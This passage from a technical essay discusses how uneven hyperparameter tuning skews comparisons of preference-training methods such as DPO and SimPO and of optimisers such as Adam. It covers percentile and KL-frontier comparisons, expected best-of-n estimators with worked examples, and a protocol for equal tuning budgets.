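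| SimPO against DPO | 51.1 to 47.5 | 3.6 | 54.3 to 44.3 | 10.0 |
| SimPO against LN-DPO | 51.1 to 46.4 | 4.7 | 50.1 to 47.3 | 2.9 |

DPO fell much further behind both alternatives at the 75th percentile, and a relatively large share of its settings scored below the SFT model. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend SimPO as a starting point for users who can't run a large search, mainly because it was less sensitive to its hyperparameters and gave shorter answers.

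The different numbers of settings don't explain DPO's fall. If all of a method's settings were equally good and their scores differed only because of noise, the best of DPO's 40 settings would score about 1.5 standard deviations of the noise above the 75th percentile, and the best of SimPO's 192 about 2.0. SimPO would then have fallen further, but DPO did. Under the same assumption, the 75th percentile is about 0.67 standard deviations above the method's true score however many settings are tried, so it is fairer than the peak when one method has nearly five times as many settings.

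The ranges of the grids are a more serious problem. DPO's highest beta is 50 times its lowest, compared with 3.5 times for LN-DPO and 2.5 times for SimPO. This matters because a percentile depends on how many bad settings the researchers include. DPO generally did better at lower betas in this experiment, so the runs at 0.3 and 0.5, which make up 16 of the 40 settings, were probably among its weaker ones. If all 16 were in the bottom three quarters, removing them would change the 75th-percentile model from about the tenth best to about the sixth best, without any change to DPO itself.

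SimPO's grid, in contrast, stays close to values that Meng and colleagues had already found to work, although Ahrabian and colleagues extended beta downwards. SimPO therefore benefited from tuning done before the search began. This is partly fair, since users can start from the same published values. But DPO also has published recommendations, and the 75th percentile of a wide grid doesn't show how DPO performs for someone who follows them. The plots of individual DPO runs are more useful here, and show that lower betas gave higher but more variable scores. Ahrabian and colleagues recommend a beta of 0.05 as the best compromise.

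The ranking may also depend on the experiment, which covers one base model, one training dataset and one reward model, with answers limited to 256 tokens. Adkins and colleagues object more generally that percentiles describe a user who picks settings at random, which practitioners don't do. Someone who tries a beta of 0.5, sees almost no change from the SFT model and moves to 0.05 will do better than the 75th percentile suggests. The comparison is still good evidence that methods with similar peaks can perform very differently at other settings, but the size of DPO's disadvantage depends on the grid.

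### Plots of score against KL divergence

Another way to avoid a shared beta axis is to plot each trained model's score against its KL divergence from the SFT model. This divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers sampled from the trained model, so it measures how far training has moved the model.

Changing beta also changes this distance. Under the earlier formula for normally distributed rewards, $\eta = V/(2\beta^2)$, halving beta quadruples the distance. Real training doesn't follow this formula exactly, but lowering beta still increases the distance. Suppose method A scores 24 at a distance of 10 and method B scores 28 at a distance of 30, both with a beta of 0.1. If lowering A's beta brings it to a distance of 30 and a score of 28, B's four-point lead came from its greater distance, not from a better method.

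Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL divergence in the original DPO paper. They trained GPT-2-large to write positive film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They ran DPO at betas of 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5, and PPO with target KL divergences of 3, 6, 9 and 12. Including the other baselines, they did 22 runs, and they measured reward and KL divergence after every 100 training steps. A method's frontier consists of its models with the highest reward at each KL divergence.

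DPO had the highest frontier at every distance, even compared with versions of PPO that trained directly on the true reward. Rafailov and colleagues had tuned one of those versions further, so the baselines weren't all left at their defaults. The result is stronger than a win at one beta because it doesn't depend on which DPO beta is matched with which PPO target. But a frontier is made of maximum scores, so a method with more runs or more saved models has more chances to raise its frontier by luck.

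For most tasks, nobody knows the true reward, so researchers use a reward model or a judge instead. Gorbatovski and colleagues plotted length-controlled win rates against KL divergence and added betas for some methods to reach the ends of the frontier. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) compares a new algorithm, KLQ, with PPO by varying the KL penalty on two datasets. The frontiers were very similar, and the paper attributes most of the differences to noise. The baseline had the tuning advantage here, because the default hyperparameters came from earlier work on PPO. KLQ might improve with its own search, but frontiers plotted at PPO's settings don't show by how much.

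How researchers measure the distance can change the comparison. Rafailov and colleagues summed the divergence over each whole answer the trained model generated, which tends to give shorter answers a lower total. In Ahrabian and colleagues' experiment, the best SimPO model had a total divergence 20.7% below DPO's, but its answers were 22.9% shorter, and its divergence per token was only 3.6% lower. Meng and colleagues instead measured divergence on the preferred answers in held-out data. This can miss changes in the answers the model generates, so their distances aren't comparable with those of Rafailov and colleagues.

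A smaller KL divergence from the reference model isn't always better. On Mistral-Base, Meng and colleagues got higher win rates with smaller betas despite the larger divergence, and they suggest that staying close to a weak reference model may not help. Divergence matters more to users who want to preserve the model's other abilities. Ahrabian and colleagues suggest that LN-DPO may be a better choice than SimPO for these users because it still uses a reference model. But they didn't test those abilities, which would require also plotting scores on tasks such as mathematics against KL divergence.

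## Giving every method the same tuning budget

The obvious remedy for uneven tuning is to give every method the same tuning budget, but researchers first have to decide whether to equalise the number of settings they try, the compute they use, or the care they take over the search ranges. They could still favour one method under any of these definitions.

### Settings, compute and search ranges

The simplest way to measure a tuning budget is to count the settings tried. Researchers often list a few values for each hyperparameter and train every combination, so methods with more hyperparameters get more settings. Four learning rates and three betas make 12 settings. If a new method also has a margin with four values, its grid has 48. The new method gets four times as many tries, even though both methods use the same number of values for each hyperparameter they share. If the margin has no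 effect, the 48 runs just repeat the same 12 settings four times, but they still give the new method more chances of a lucky score if each run has its own seed.

Drawing 12 random settings for each method removes this advantage. The method with the margin must then cover a larger space with the same number of tries, which is fair because its users face the same problem. Random draws also test 12 learning rates instead of the grid's four. But researchers can still favor one method despite the equal count, by trying settings informally before the search or by training that method three times as long per setting.

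Giving every method the same compute budget accounts for some methods taking longer to train. *DeepOBS* (2019), a benchmark suite for optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into weight updates), recommends this, particularly when methods have different numbers of hyperparameters. But a method with fast code then gets more tries than a baseline that runs on an old library. Researchers also have to decide what to count towards the budget. ROPO generates new answers during training, and a judge has to score every setting of every method.

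The choice of search range can handicap a baseline even when every method gets the same number of tries. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues demonstrated this with AdamW, the standard optimiser for language models, in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms* (2023). They drew 100 hyperparameter settings from a narrow range and 100 from a broad range that contained it, then simulated searches with 20 tries. The narrow range gave better results on all eight training tasks. For one image classifier, the median error was 22.0% with the narrow range and 23.6% with the broad one.

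On a logarithmic scale, the narrow range covers 39% of the broad range for the learning rate and 25% for weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. Only about two of every 20 draws from the broad range therefore fall inside the narrow range for both. A researcher could search a narrow range for the new method and a broad one for the baseline, and truthfully report 20 tries for each.

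Searching the same hyperparameter range for every method can still favour one of them. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) found that the best weight decay was about 0.6 for the optimiser Lion and 0.1 for AdamW, so a shared range centred on 0.1 would favour AdamW. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a survey of optimisers, warns about this error as well as the more familiar one of leaving AdamW at its defaults. The problem is more extreme for DPO and SimPO because their betas multiply different quantities.

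The care people put into tuning is the hardest thing to equalise because nobody can measure it. *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013) gives two reasons for not tuning by hand in a comparison: people may be more skilled with methods they know, and they may want one method to win. With random search, people no longer pick the individual values, but someone still has to set the range.

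A fair comparison also requires tuning every method for the same goal. Dahl and colleagues tuned an image classifier for two training lengths, one 25% longer than the other, and got nearly the same median error (22.6% and 22.7%). Someone who took the longer run from an earlier paper as a speed baseline would overstate how much faster a new method is, because the earlier researchers weren't trying to finish quickly. Similarly, a DPO setting chosen for its raw win rate may be a poor baseline when comparing length-controlled win rates.

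### The dispute over Adam

Researchers who compare optimisers have argued about tuning for years. In 2017, Wilson and colleagues reported that Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight, led to worse test results than older methods without this feature. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019), in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, traced the result to the search. Wilson and colleagues had tuned the learning rate and its schedule but left Adam's other hyperparameters at their defaults. One of these is a constant, $\epsilon$, that most people treat as mere protection against division by zero. Adam's step for a single weight is roughly

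$$\frac{\alpha\, m}{\sqrt{v} + \epsilon},$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $m$ a running average of recent gradients and $v$ a running average of their squares. If $\epsilon$ is much larger than $\sqrt{v}$, the denominator is almost constant and the step is close to $(\alpha/\epsilon)\,m$. This is the step that momentum, one of the older methods, takes with a learning rate proportional to $\alpha/\epsilon$. Adam can therefore imitate momentum, and with perfect tuning it can't do worse.

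Choi and colleagues repeated the original search on one image task and got the same ranking. When they also tuned $\epsilon$ and the momentum hyperparameter, all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. On another image task, Adam did worse than momentum when they tuned only the learning rate, but better when they tuned everything. The best $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude across four tasks. On one of these tasks, the best value for a close relative of Adam was 9,475, while the usual default for Adam is $10^{-8}$.

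Teja S, Mai and colleagues (2019), in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning*, objected that Choi and colleagues had picked the search ranges separately for each task, which takes knowledge that a user with a new dataset doesn't have. They propose treating the search range, expressed as a probability distribution over settings, as part of the method. It should be the same for every dataset and ideally supplied by the method's inventors. On nine tasks, tuning only Adam's learning rate was the most likely to give the best result at every budget they tested. Tuning all of Adam's hyperparameters was still 2 to 3% behind at the largest budgets.

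However, they fitted their own distributions to settings that had done well on the same benchmark suite, so the distributions weren't independent of the tasks. They also didn't count this calibration as part of the budget.

The two papers mostly address different questions. With unlimited tries, tuning more hyperparameters can only help, but with only a dozen tries it can hurt, because many of them test bad combinations. For preference training, the objection to separate ranges matters most. If a paper searches SimPO's gamma near 1.6 for one model and near 0.3 for another, it has already tuned for each dataset before the official search begins.

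### AlgoPerf: search ranges as part of the method

The AlgoPerf benchmark, which Dahl and colleagues designed for the industry consortium MLCommons, gives every training algorithm the same tuning budget. Each team submits an algorithm with a search range, which must be the same for all tasks, and the organisers draw settings from that range. Because teams choose the ranges for their own algorithms, no method's result depends on how carefully a competitor tunes it. In the first competition, each algorithm got five settings per task. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers repeated this search five times and used the median result.

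A separate track allows no tuning outside the timed training run, so most entries use a single setting for all tasks. The winner of this track trained about 10% faster than the baseline from the other track on the seven tasks that both completed, even though that baseline had five tries per task.

For the 2026 round, *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) tested 100 settings for each of four algorithms on nine tasks. Each score in the table is the time limit divided by the time needed to reach a target, averaged over the tasks, so higher is better.

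| Algorithm | Hyperparameters tuned | Best single setting | Best setting for each task | Share retained by the single setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 3 | 0.989 | 1.509 | 65.5% |
| DiLoCo | 4 | 0.786 | 1.279 | 61.4% |
| Muon | 5 | 0.927 | 1.973 | 47.0% |
| AdEMAMix | 7 | 0.583 | 1.403 | 41.5% |

Muon is far ahead when the best setting is chosen for each dataset, but NAdamW is slightly ahead when a single setting is used for all of them. With five or fewer tries, DiLoCo did best, because only one of its 100 settings scored 0.2 or less, compared with at least 70 for each of the others. So any of the three algorithms could win, depending on the budget and the selection rule. The exact scores are less certain, because some of the times were extrapolated from runs that missed the target, and choosing the best of 100 settings for each task adds some selection bias.

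### The expected best-of-n score

Researchers can show the result for every tuning budget up to the size of their search, instead of fixing one budget. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2019) proposed doing this with the expected best-of-$n$ score, which is the average score of the best of $n$ randomly drawn settings.

Let $F(v)$ be the probability that a random setting scores at most $v$. As with the maximum of several noisy scores, the best of $n$ independent draws is at most $v$ with probability $F(v)^n$. After a search with $B$ settings, sort the scores from lowest to highest as $x_{(1)}, \dots, x_{(B)}$. A share $i/B$ of them is at or below the $i$-th score, so the estimate is

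$$V_n = \sum_{i=1}^{B} x_{(i)} \left[\left(\frac{i}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{B}\right)^n\right].$$

The bracket is the probability that the $i$-th score is the best of $n$ draws. In an invented example, methods P and Q have five settings each. P scores 20, 22, 23, 24 and 30, and Q scores 25, 25, 25, 26 and 26. For $n=2$, the weights on P's scores are 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25, so its expected best score is 25.56. For Q, both draws score 25 with probability $0.6^2 = 0.36$, so the expected best score is $0.36 \times 25 + 0.64 \times 26 = 25.64$.

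| Settings tried ($n$) | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.80 | 25.40 |
| 2 | 25.56 | 25.64 |
| 3 | 26.63 | 25.78 |

Q is better for someone who can do only one or two runs, and P is better for someone who can do three. An ordinary results table would show only 30 against 26.

The ranking of real methods can also change with the budget. In *Show Your Work*, a simple logistic regression classified the sentiment of film reviews better than a neural network when fewer than about ten hyperparameter settings were tried, but the neural network did better with more.

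### Three estimators of the same curve

$V_n$ treats the five observed scores as if they were the whole distribution, and allows the same setting to come up twice. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2021), in *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum*, compared it with two alternatives. The estimator $U_n$, which other researchers had proposed, averages the best score over all sets of $n$ different settings. A third, $W_n$, allows repeats but ignores the order of the draws, which gives more weight to low scores. Applied to P and Q, they give:

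| $n$ | $V_n$: P, Q | $U_n$: P, Q | $W_n$: P, Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.80, 25.40 | 23.80, 25.40 | 23.80, 25.40 |
| 2 | 25.56, 25.64 | 26.00, 25.70 | 25.27, 25.60 |
| 3 | 26.63, 25.78 | 27.50, 25.90 | 26.11, 25.71 |

At a budget of two, P wins with $U_n$ but loses with the other two estimators. With so few settings, the crossing point is only a rough guide.

$U_n$ is unbiased, meaning it is right on average over many repeated searches. $V_n$ tends to be too low, and $W_n$ lower still. However, $U_n$ has the highest variance from one search to the next, and $W_n$ the lowest. In simulations with 30 settings per search, $V_n$ had the lowest mean squared error, which is the squared bias plus the variance.

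The 2021 paper also tested how often each estimator picks the wrong method. It repeatedly drew searches of 15 to 30 settings from 100 real settings for a neural network and 100 for a simpler text classifier, then compared the two methods at the full budget. $U_n$ ranked the worse method first more often than $V_n$ or $W_n$ did. Dodge and colleagues recommend $V_n$.

When $n$ equals the number of settings in the search, $U_n$ is the highest score, so the test also shows that the usual practice of comparing two maxima was the least reliable of the three options. But the test covers only one pair of methods. $V_n$ and $W_n$ understate a method most when it has a few very good settings, so they could do worse in a comparison where such a method really is better.

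### What the curve requires and what it leaves in

The formula raises $F(v)$ to the power $n$, which is valid only if the draws are independent and come from the same distribution. Tuning by hand breaks this assumption, and so does a search program that uses earlier scores to choose the next setting. If researchers apply the formula to a grid, the curve shows the result of picking points from that grid at random. Adding bad settings to a baseline's grid would therefore lower the baseline's curve, just as high betas probably lowered DPO's 75th percentile in the comparison by Ahrabian and colleagues.

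The curve also doesn't remove selection bias, because it estimates the expected maximum of noisy scores. If all settings are equally good and each score has one point of independent noise, the curve still rises by 1.63 points between one try and twelve, which a reader could mistake for a benefit of tuning.

Researchers can correct this by ranking the settings on one set of prompts and scoring them on another. In the formula, they replace $x_{(i)}$ with the new score of the setting that ranked $i$-th on the first set. Suppose P's best setting drops from 30 to 25 on new prompts and all other scores stay the same. P's value for three tries then falls from 26.63 to 24.19, and Q becomes better at every budget.

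### A protocol for preference training

A comparison of preference-training methods can combine these ideas as follows:

1. Before the first official run, write down the data conditions, the search ranges, the number of settings per method and the score that will decide between them. Each method has its own ranges, which stay the same for all data conditions. Take them from published values, or from equally many pilot runs on a dataset outside the comparison.
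2. Draw equally many random settings for each method, using a logarithmic scale for the learning rate and beta. Include the published default as one of the settings if there is one. Train every setting on every data condition and record the compute, including failed runs.
3. Score the models on held-out development prompts. Note the best setting for each condition and the setting with the best average over all conditions.
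4. Retrain these settings and the defaults with at least three new seeds, and leave out the runs that won the search.
5. Score the retrained models once, on test prompts that played no part in the choice. Don't return to the search afterwards.
6. Publish the default, single-setting and per-dataset results side by side, with all selected values, the search ranges and every development score.

If a method's best setting is at the edge of its range, the researchers can widen the range before step 4, as long as the other methods get the same number of extra draws. Retraining has a precedent in AlgoPerf, where Dahl and colleagues reran the winner of their search with 20 new seeds and based the benchmark's target on the median, so that one lucky run couldn't set it.

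Testing 12 settings for each of two methods under four data conditions takes 96 runs. Retraining takes at most 60 more if only the baseline has a default setting. The same search supplies both the single-setting and the per-dataset results, so reporting both requires more retraining but no more searching.

The single setting is still partly fitted to the four conditions in the table. To estimate how well it would work on a fifth dataset, researchers can choose a setting using three conditions, test it on the fourth, and repeat this for each condition. This requires retraining a few more models but no new search runs.

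The selected hyperparameters can show whether a method's new component contributed to its score. In the 2026 AlgoPerf ranking, second place went to a version of AdEMAMix, which adds a slow-moving average of past gradients to AdamW. Its setting introduced this average gradually over 500,000 training steps, but the tasks had only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The average therefore had almost no effect, and the entry was in practice a well-tuned AdamW. A version that did use the average came twelfth out of 13. Tuning can also disable the new component of a preference-training method. For example, Dr. DPO becomes ordinary DPO when $\beta'$ is very large.

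Few papers publish enough detail for readers to check whether every method got the same tuning budget. In a sample of 50 natural language processing papers from 2018, *Show Your Work* found that 74% gave at least some of the best hyperparameter values, but only 10% gave the number of settings tried and 8% gave the search ranges.

### Selection in experiments with noisy labels

In experiments with flipped labels, the procedure that selects the hyperparameters must also not use the true noise level or the clean labels. It can use anything a real user would have, such as the noisy validation pairs, a judge model that never saw the labels, or an estimate of the noise level from the data. One test is whether the selection code would run unchanged on a purchased dataset whose error rate is unknown.

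A method can use one setting for all noise levels or a different setting for each and still satisfy this rule, provided the same blind procedure chose the settings. The rule also applies to the number of passes through the data, so using clean test labels to pick the best stopping point is oracle selection, even if all the other hyperparameters stay fixed.

A small set of carefully checked pairs is a reasonable exception. For example, a company might pay experts to check 300 pairs. Every method in the comparison should then have access to the same pairs, and the paper should list them as a requirement.

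### Development and unseen evaluations

Held-out prompts from the same benchmark show whether a setting was lucky with particular prompts, but not whether it suits only that benchmark's style of question or its judge. *Tulu 3* (2024), which describes an open family of language models, used a stricter separation, with one suite of benchmarks for making decisions during development and an unseen suite for evaluating only the final models. For example, MMLU, a test of knowledge, was in the development suite, while DeepMind Mathematics was in the unseen one. The developers also removed overlaps between the training data and the evaluations.

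In preference training, researchers could choose settings on AlpacaEval 2 and report final results on Arena-Hard. But both benchmarks originally used GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, so the final evaluation should also use a different judge. If a method leads on AlpacaEval 2 but not on Arena-Hard, that doesn't prove the lead was noise, because the method may be better at the kinds of tasks in AlpacaEval 2.

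An unseen suite also stops being unseen once researchers make decisions based on its results. The next paper therefore needs to use a new suite, or at least to state which earlier results its authors had looked at.

Results from the first AlgoPerf competition suggest that the benefit of testing on unseen tasks can be hard to demonstrate. The competition included modified tasks that the teams hadn't seen, but leaving them out of the scoring changed little except that two entries swapped places. The organisers recommended dropping these tasks because of their cost, though they note that having hidden tasks may have discouraged teams from overfitting.

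### Objections to equal tuning

The most common objection is that tuning every method takes too much compute. The first AlgoPerf competition took about 49,000 hours on machines with eight GPUs. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports training 2,900 models in roughly 30,000 GPU-hours, even though its researchers tuned on shorter runs and reused the settings for longer ones. But these projects compared many methods. A paper with one new method and one main baseline can split whatever budget it has between them. If there is enough compute for 12 search runs, giving each method six is fairer than giving one method all 12. Short runs can also eliminate the worst settings first.

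An equal search can still give an unfair advantage to a baseline that years of use have already tuned. *Show Your Work* concedes that nobody can measure how much past experience has narrowed the search ranges for popular methods, and that there may be no simple way to make a comparison fair. But a popular method can be run with poor values. Several papers on new optimisers had run AdamW with a recipe from GPT-3. Wen and colleagues found that changing only its learning rate made training up to twice as fast for a model with about 100 million parameters, which is as large as the speedups that many of the new optimisers claimed. Against a well-tuned AdamW, no optimiser was more than 1.4 times as fast, and for models with 1.2 billion parameters the advantage fell to about 1.1 times. There was even less evidence for DPO's beta of 0.1, which began as a barely tuned first guess.

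People who use a baseline benefit from past experience with it, so that experience should count in a comparison. Including the default hyperparameters among the settings tried for the baseline does this without assuming that they are right for the new model and dataset.

Some researchers prefer to compare methods at their default settings. This is a good test for users who won't tune, and AlgoPerf's single-setting entries show that it can work. But the new method needs a default that its inventors chose before they saw the datasets in the table. If they picked the "default" because it did best on those datasets, the comparison is again between a tuned method and an untuned one. The result also applies only to the two defaults, and the ranking may change if someone tunes either method.

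### What a small laboratory can do

A group with only a few GPUs can't follow the full protocol on four data conditions. A reasonable minimum is to compare the new method with the strongest baseline on one condition, trying six settings for each method, including the baseline's default. Retraining both winners with two new seeds makes 16 runs in total. The group can choose the settings on 300 of AlpacaEval 2's prompts and use the other 505 for the final score. This raises the standard error of a 20% win rate from 1.4 to 1.8 points, but that modest loss of precision is worth accepting because it keeps the final score from being inflated by settings that happened to do well on the prompts used to choose them.

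If even this takes too much compute, the group can give the baseline more tries than the new method. If the new method still wins, tuning it more wouldn't reverse the result. If it loses, the comparison is inconclusive, because the smaller search may be the reason.

Shared lists of settings could reduce the compute needed for hyperparameter searches. *Using a thousand optimization tasks to learn hyperparameter search strategies* (2020) split 1,162 training tasks in half, learned a list of good settings from one half and tested it on the other. Working through the list was much more efficient than random search. A similar list for DPO, based on many models and preference datasets, would let a small group tune a baseline reasonably well in a few tries.

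Publishing the search ranges, the number of tries and all the scores takes no extra compute. A group that can't tune its baseline can at least say so and limit its claim to the settings it ran.
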